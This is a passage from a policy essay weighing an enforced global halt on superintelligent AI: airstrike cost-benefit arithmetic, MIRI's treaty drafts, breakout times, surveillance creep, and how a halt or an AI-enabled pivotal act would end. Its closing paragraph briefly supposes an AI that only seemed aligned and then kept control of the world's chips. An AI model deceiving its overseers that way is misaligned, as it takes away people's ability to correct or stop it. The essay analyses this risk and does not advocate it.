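Some supporters of an enforced halt accept all this and argue that the danger outweighs it. Their argument needs numbers. Suppose that an airstrike on a nuclear power has a 1% chance of starting a war that kills one billion people. The expected cost is 1% of a billion, or ten million deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion. To save as many lives on average as it costs, the strike must reduce the chance of extinction by

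ten million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0012, or about 0.12 percentage points.

If the chance of extinction was 10% before the strike, the strike would have to reduce it to below about 9.88%. That is a small reduction, but the required reduction grows quickly with the risk and size of the war.

| Chance that the strike starts a nuclear war | Deaths in that war | Expected deaths | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
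|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 billion | 10 million | 0.12 percentage points |
| 10% | 1 billion | 100 million | 1.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 5 billion | 500 million | 6.1 percentage points |
| 50% | 5 billion | 2.5 billion | 30 percentage points |

Whether a strike clears this bar depends on how much it changes the risk that ASI kills everyone. That change can be small even if the total risk is close to certainty. A strike prevents the catastrophe only if the site is what the intelligence services think it is, the project there would otherwise have killed everyone, and the strike stops it permanently. A project that moves underground may still kill everyone a few years later.

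If each of these has a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the strike cuts the risk by 12.5 percentage points, about a hundred times what the first row of the table requires. If the chances are instead 10% that the intelligence is right, 5% that the project would be fatal, and 20% that the strike stops it permanently, the strike cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, slightly less than required. Each set of guesses seems defensible for some data centre, so the calculation is much less conclusive than its precise figures suggest.

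It also leaves out the ways a strike could increase the risk. If the country responded as some historians think Iraq did, by starting a secret programme with fewer precautions, the figure for the reduction might be negative. The critic who imagined the Chinese ultimatum also pointed out that governments willing to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to spend enormous sums on alignment. Extinction should then be less likely than it is today, and a strike would have less risk to remove.

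### Counting people not yet born

So far the calculation includes only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and many philosophers think this makes it far worse than a disaster that kills most people but lets humanity recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if the Earth remained habitable for another billion years.

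If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake instead of 8.2 billion, cutting the probability of extinction by one in a billion would offset ten million expected deaths. Even if war were certain and killed a billion people, a cut of one in ten million would be enough. Nobody can estimate the effect of an airstrike that precisely, so nearly any war could pass the test if its supporters thought it reduced the risk slightly.

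The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the strike doesn't quite fall to zero, because a nuclear war could also endanger the long-term future. If the strike has a 1% chance of causing the war, and the war has a one in a thousand chance of leading to extinction, then the strike adds one in 100,000 to the risk of extinction. It has to reduce the risk from AI by at least that much, which is ten thousand times more than one in a billion. But the billion people who would die in the war would now hardly affect the answer, which depends almost entirely on whether the strike makes extinction slightly more or less likely.

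Many critics see this as a reason to distrust the method. In a 2021 article, the philosopher Peter Singer warned against making extinction humanity's overriding concern, and recalled that Lenin and Stalin had justified their crimes by the communist future they expected. A planner who uses these numbers can make almost any present loss look trivial by imagining a larger future, and the people who would die can't correct the estimate. In a related problem that Yudkowsky named "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, a stranger demands money and threatens to harm an unimaginably large number of people, so that even a tiny chance that the threat is real seems to justify paying.

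Yudkowsky and other supporters of a halt would answer that their case doesn't rely on tiny chances, since they think ASI would very probably kill everyone. That is a fair answer about the danger as a whole, but less so about a single data centre. Yudkowsky also argues, rightly, that a belief isn't false just because someone could use it to justify violence. Singer's warning doesn't make extinction any less likely, but it does give governments a reason to set limits in advance on what they will do to prevent extinction, such as requiring a vote before an attack, because the argument from future generations will always seem to favour making an exception.

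### The risk of leaving the data centre alone

A better reply, which supporters of an enforced halt also give to AI companies, is that building ASI is itself a gamble with other people's lives. North Korea has about 26 million people. If its ASI killed everyone, about 99.7% of the dead would be foreigners who had no say in the project. Even a 1% chance of killing everyone would mean an expected loss of 82 million lives.

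International law partly supports this. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter that damaged farms and forests in the United States. It found that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious harm in another state. But Canada had agreed to the tribunal, the damage had already happened, and the remedy was compensation and control of the fumes. Compensation would be useless after extinction, which is the best reason to let other countries act earlier over AI than they could over a smelter.

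The reply therefore weakens the non-party's complaint considerably, because a government can't object that it never consented to the halt while it risks other people's lives without their consent. The reply would justify strong pressure, such as cutting off chips and demanding inspections, even if the danger was quite uncertain. It would probably justify destroying an empty data centre if the evidence was good and nothing else had worked. It is a much less convincing answer to the people who would die in a nuclear retaliation, because most of them would have had no part in the decision to develop the AI or the decision to attack.

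It also doesn't make any particular coalition the right judge. Companies in the United States and China have taken the most risk with AI, and a small country might find it hard to accept an attack by either as a defence of humanity. MIRI's draft does apply the same rule to them, since any party may attack another that breaks the limits, so on paper a small country could bomb a data centre in the United States.

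## Who holds power during the halt, and how it ends

A successful halt would leave most of the world's AI chips in the United States and China, under inspection but still running. Governments would have registers of chips, staff who interview researchers, and legal powers to close laboratories. One of the main objections to pivotal acts is that whoever performed one would keep the power afterwards, so it is reasonable to ask what governments could do with these resources and powers.

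### What each plan leaves behind

Anyone who had an AI melt the world's GPUs would still own the AI, and would have to keep using it to stop people from making new GPUs. An AI that can find and destroy chips in every country can presumably do many other things, and even its owners might not know what it would do next. Outsiders couldn't check what the owners were asking it to do, because they would have no comparable AI to help them and the owners could turn inspectors away.

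Under a halt, nobody should have such an AI. The most capable systems would be the ones that already existed when the halt began, and a great many people would still be using them, as would governments. MIRI's treaty doesn't stop governments from using existing AI to watch their own citizens. The halt also gives them information about AI developers and the right to refuse permission, and MIRI's two versions distribute these very differently.

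In the draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the international agency would keep the details of a declared training run to itself unless it found a breach. If the agency neither answered a developer's request within 30 days nor asked for more time, the developer could go ahead. All the members would fund the agency.

Under the November version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, anyone planning a run above 10²² FLOP would have to open all the training code and data to inspection. The technical body would share what it learned with the United States and China, so a French company, for example, would be showing its methods to the governments of its main competitors. Inspectors couldn't take data away, and no country could use another's finished model without the owner's permission, but inspectors could still remember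 the methods they saw. The two countries would also pay for the technical body, and both would have to approve any sale of chip-making machines, even between members, so they could keep every other country from ever making its own AI chips.

| | After an AI-enabled pivotal act | Halt under a 15-member council | Halt under the United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful AI in use | The owners' AI, perhaps far ahead of any other | AIs from before the halt | AIs from before the halt |
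| Who sees what developers are doing | The owners, if their AI is watching | The agency, which tells members about breaches | The technical body and both countries |
| Who can permit training above the limit | The owners | Two thirds of the council | The two countries together |
| Who can check on those in charge | Nobody | The other members | Mainly each other |

In the last column, two governments hold a great deal of power, but mostly to monitor and forbid. They would need thousands of officials to use it, some of whom might object or leak, whereas the owners of an AI that had melted the GPUs would need hardly anyone.

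### Whether the hosts could break out

In arms control, a breakout is a rush to acquire a forbidden weapon before anyone else can stop it. During a halt, the countries with the most supervised chips would have the best chance of a breakout.

Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at 40% of their theoretical speed, which is fairly ordinary. It would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours. It could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest in 2025, in about five months. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep that country at least a year away from having enough uranium for one bomb.

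Nobody knows whether a five-month run would produce ASI. MIRI admits that keeping the chips shortens the time to a breakout, and that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world dismantled both the chips and the factories. MIRI would still keep them so that people can go on using existing AI, and because it thinks other countries would notice a breakout and intervene. Gathering the chips into a few declared places would help, since large sites are easier to watch and to disable.

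That argument is quite good for most countries but much weaker for the two most important ones, the United States and China. If either expelled its inspectors, only the other could seriously threaten to stop it. The rule that a country must give up its chips before leaving the treaty has the same weakness, because it is hard to imagine anyone collecting them from an unwilling superpower.

The November report suggests some stronger measures but leaves them out of the draft. Each of the two countries could install switches in the other's chips to disable them permanently. New chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Or the main data centres could be located in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement. The report quotes an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to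 develop. Until then, a host might be able to remove the switch before anyone used it.

The United States and China could also break out together, and under the November version they could do so legally. The technical body can authorise training above the limit for activities that its Director-General considers safe, and the two countries appoint the Director-General and can dismiss them. A joint American and Chinese project to build ASI could begin as one of these exceptions, and no other country could veto it. The website draft protects against this much better, because an exception needs the approval of two thirds of a council that includes countries from every region.

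### The case that a halt leads to tyranny

AI researcher Nora Belrose warned in 2023 that enforcing a global pause could lead to worldwide tyranny, and she counted a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. She also expected enforcement to get harder every year. If chips kept improving at their 2006 to 2021 rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

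Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI policy, worried that same year that a pause might never end. He pointed out that moratoriums on technologies have tended either to lapse fairly soon or to become permanent. Enforcing a ban on AI indefinitely might require something close to a world government. If he and Belrose are both right, the authority enforcing the halt would have to become more intrusive over time to keep it in place.

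Nick Bostrom describes where this could lead in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), though he is writing about dangerous inventions in general. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Treaties and police would not have been enough, because somebody in any large city would eventually have done it. To prevent this, a government might have to watch everyone all the time. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" worn around the neck, with cameras and microphones that computers monitor for signs of trouble. He does not recommend building this system, and he discusses how a despot might abuse it, but he thinks it might be the only way to survive a sufficiently dangerous and easy technology.

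Real nuclear weapons were not like that, which is why Yudkowsky can cite the NPT as a success that needed no world dictatorship. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with inspectors, seals and about 1,400 cameras, and few people outside the industry notice.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is fair for the early years of a halt, when training a powerful AI would take thousands of chips that come from a few factories. It becomes less reliable later, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium however clever its design, while there is no known minimum number of chips needed to train a powerful AI.

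The nuclear treaty also shows a milder danger than tyranny. It let five countries keep their weapons and committed them to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later all five still have them. A small country that joined the halt might have less reason to fear a world dictator than a temporary American and Chinese privilege that lasts indefinitely.

### How far monitoring would have to reach

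Supporters also reply that the ban would affect few people, since hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s. We can see how long this would remain true by working out what 16 H100s could do.

An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training. At 40% of that speed, the time that 16 of them need for 10²² FLOP is

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days.

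They would need a hundred times as long, about five years, for 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's own figures of one week and two years are lower because it assumes that the owner uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but double the speed, and reaches 50% of the maximum speed. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year run would be unprecedented and that someone might detect it. Since clusters this small are hard to find, the rule depends partly on an illegal run taking too long to be worth the trouble.

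Better methods would change that. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, roughly a threefold fall each year. Their uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. MIRI says more recent data seems to show a much faster trend. The table shows how long 16 H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP when the halt begins, if nobody restricted research.

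| Years since the halt began | If the computation needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 1 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 10 weeks | 8 days |
| 4 | 3 weeks | 34 hours |
| 5 | 1 week | 6 hours |

At the threefold rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take only 10²² after about 4.2 years, or after about 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. Developers could then build something as capable as the largest model the treaty allows without having to report it.

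A model of that size needn't be dangerous. The largest runs of 2025 used about 500 times as much computation, and MIRI didn't think those models were dangerous in the relevant sense either. One reader of the November report calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat such a run, and suggested allowing clusters of 64. But the same progress would reduce the computation needed for even a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run to 10²² FLOP in about ten years at the threefold rate, or six at the sixfold rate, and MIRI expects that the halt might have to last for decades.

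The inspectors could respond by lowering the limits. To keep up with threefold annual progress, they would have to reduce the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to about five after one year and fewer than two after two. By the third year they would be monitoring single chips. MIRI accepts that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. It isn't sure that anyone could monitor them, and says that doing so would be "certainly not morally desirable". It therefore agrees with its critics that an enforced halt could lead to pressure to monitor home computers.

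### Why the treaty restricts research

MIRI proposes stopping the progress itself with a ban on research. If the ban reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 20%, the hundredfold fall would take about 25 years instead of four. The limits on chips would also slow research, because researchers need chips to test new methods. MIRI answers Belrose's point about hardware in the same way, with a ban on designing better chips.

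Even if progress is slow on average, it could jump suddenly. According to Ho and colleagues, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was by itself worth about two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also find a way to build AI that hardly depends on specialised chips. The November report would therefore have the technical body test models trained within the limits, to see whether a given amount of computation has started to produce more capable AI. If it has, the body could lower the limits or ban more research.

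MIRI calls its initial thresholds a gamble, because nobody knows how much computation ASI needs. It compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff, where it is sensible to brake hard. It hopes the real danger lies well above the present frontier. In that case, the limits would be stricter than necessary and people would lose some useful AI, but inspectors would have several years before they had to check smaller machines.

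Enforcing the research ban means monitoring researchers instead of the owners of home computers. There is some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. The United States has remained a democracy under this rule. It also controlled the export of encryption as a weapon of war until 1996, but by then people all over the world were using it.

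AI research today is more like encryption than 1940s bomb design because knowledge of it is widespread. Few people do the most advanced work, but MIRI estimates that several million to tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. It admits that a few researchers with common hardware and an unusual approach would be hard to detect. Finding them might require reading private messages or planting informers, which a government could also do to spy on its critics. The tyranny objection is therefore stronger against the research ban than against the rules on chips, even though the ban keeps those rules from expanding.

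### Whether ASI threatens liberty more

MIRI grants that a government could misuse centralised data centres, monitored training and lists of researchers, but argues that the alternative is worse. If a company built an ASI that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with very little public oversight. If the ASI obeyed nobody, there would be no liberty left to protect. MIRI adds that governments already spy on their citizens and restrict exports, and that narrow powers, openness and shared international control would limit abuse.

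This is a strong reply to anyone who expects ASI soon, because a state that can inspect data centres is much less frightening than a company that can overpower every state. The same argument applies to an AI-enabled pivotal act, which would deliberately create the small, overwhelmingly powerful group that MIRI warns about.

The reply is less convincing if ASI is many decades away, or if several companies would build it at about the same time and keep one another in check. In either case, people would be accepting new police powers now to avoid something that might not have happened. The safeguards also depend on the country. An American researcher could sue an agency that went too far, but a researcher in a dictatorship would have another agency to fear. The treaty would give an existing dictatorship another reason to watch its scientists, with the approval of the rest of the world.

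### Who may end the halt, and on what evidence

Belrose expected the question of when to lift a pause to become a political quarrel with little connection to the state of safety research. MIRI's treaty has no end date, so somebody would have to decide when to lift it.

In the November version, the United States and China would hold power during the halt. They could amend the agreement or gradually raise the limit on training, but only if they both agreed. Either could therefore prolong the halt for everyone, whether because it still saw a danger or because it feared the other would win the race that followed. All members would attend a review conference every three years, but they could only offer advice. In the website draft, a majority of the council could raise the limits even if the United States and China both voted against it. Neither country seems likely to sign a treaty that would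 let others restart the race over its objection.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers should have a years-long record of solving the problems they work on, and should agree that their methods would work on an ASI. There should be strong controls against misuse, and a single, cautious project should build the ASI under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Neither of MIRI's drafts gives the public a vote, though a public statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025 asks for "strong public buy-in", as well as broad scientific agreement that ASI will be safe and controllable.

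These conditions are sensible but hard to apply. If methods that work on weak AIs can fail on strong ones, success with weak AIs can't prove that an ASI would be safe. Whoever lifts the halt will take a risk on everyone's behalf, as AI companies do now, though with better evidence and more people involved in the decision. A government that demands certainty will never lift the halt, an outcome Barnett feared and MIRI doesn't want either.

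### The dispute over the exit

Some of the sharpest criticism of MIRI's November 2025 report has come from people who also want governments to stop the race. They prefer a "controlled takeoff" or "Plan A", in which governments would first take control of AI development, as in MIRI's plan, then let it continue slowly under supervision. At each step, the most capable AIs that people could still control would do much of the research on aligning the next ones.

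One supporter of this alternative complained that MIRI's plan lacks a good exit because it slows the research that would make an exit possible. The supporter accepted that a halt might need to last decades but wasn't convinced that it would. If alignment is easier than MIRI thinks, the pace of research would matter a great deal. More years would help, but so would smarter AI assistants, plenty of chips for experiments, and stronger models to study. Belrose made a similar point in 2023, arguing that researchers learn by testing their ideas on real systems and that alignment research was poor before there were capable language models to test them on.

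The November report responds that the plan to automate alignment research is an irresponsible gamble, because early AIs may not be clever enough to solve the hard problems, and those that are may be too dangerous to trust. Its gradual route does include an end to the halt. Once the full agreement is in place, the world would work on alignment, misuse and the concentration of power, and then, in a final stage, build ASI safely. The report says very little about how either stage would work. One of its authors described the agreement as possibly the next-to-last step before AI progress resumes.

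A defender of MIRI's plan thought it would be pointless to say more now. Once researchers could present a credible safety case, meaning a documented argument that a particular system was safe enough, the council could judge it with far more knowledge than anyone has today. A team that needed more computation for a safety experiment could ask for an exception. The critic answered that if the council began approving new AIs based on safety cases, the result would be controlled takeoff anyway. The defender largely agreed, and saw a full halt as the same plan with two or three more steps.

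They still disagree on two questions that affect the decision: whether people can control an AI strong enough to do the hardest safety research, and whether a halt would last. The critic had taken part in wargames of such agreements, in which the agreements often broke down. Wargame results depend heavily on the designers' assumptions, but there is some historical support for this one. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban most of their medium-range missiles indefinitely. The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

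Even a small yearly risk of collapse adds up over a long halt. At 3% a year, an agreement has about a 14% chance of collapsing within five years and a 60% chance within thirty. After a collapse, countries would start racing again with whatever chips they had and whatever methods people had found in the meantime, so AI could improve suddenly instead of gradually. MIRI's limits on making new chips would reduce this danger somewhat. Controlled takeoff avoids some of it by finishing sooner, but its AIs would be more capable throughout, so a government that broke away would start much further ahead.

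The evidence so far supports the critics' point that MIRI has described how to halt AI development in far more detail than how to resume it. If the danger is as great as MIRI thinks, this gap isn't a reason to reject the plan, because a halt can begin before anyone has worked out what should follow. But it is a good reason to write a duty to fund alignment research into the treaty. The website draft mentions only voluntary contributions for this research, and the list of approved exceptions could easily cover safety experiments in more detail.

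### Leaving a pivotal act

The owners of an AI that had melted the GPUs could end the halt sooner than a treaty council could. Their AI would already be aligned well enough to do an enormous task without killing everyone, and they could use it to study alignment while nobody else was racing them. Yudkowsky's fifty uploaded researchers would be in a similar position, with thousands of years of thinking time. A treaty council would have neither an AI like this nor uploaded researchers, because the treaty would forbid it to build them.

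But only the owners would decide when to stop. They would judge whether the danger had passed, whether their own AI was safe, and whether to give up a power that no one could take from them. There would be no review conference and no way to withdraw. A government that suspected them of delaying for their own benefit could not inspect the AI or safely threaten them. If the owners died, their successors would inherit the AI without having promised anything. If the AI had only seemed aligned, even the owners couldn't end its control over the world's chips.
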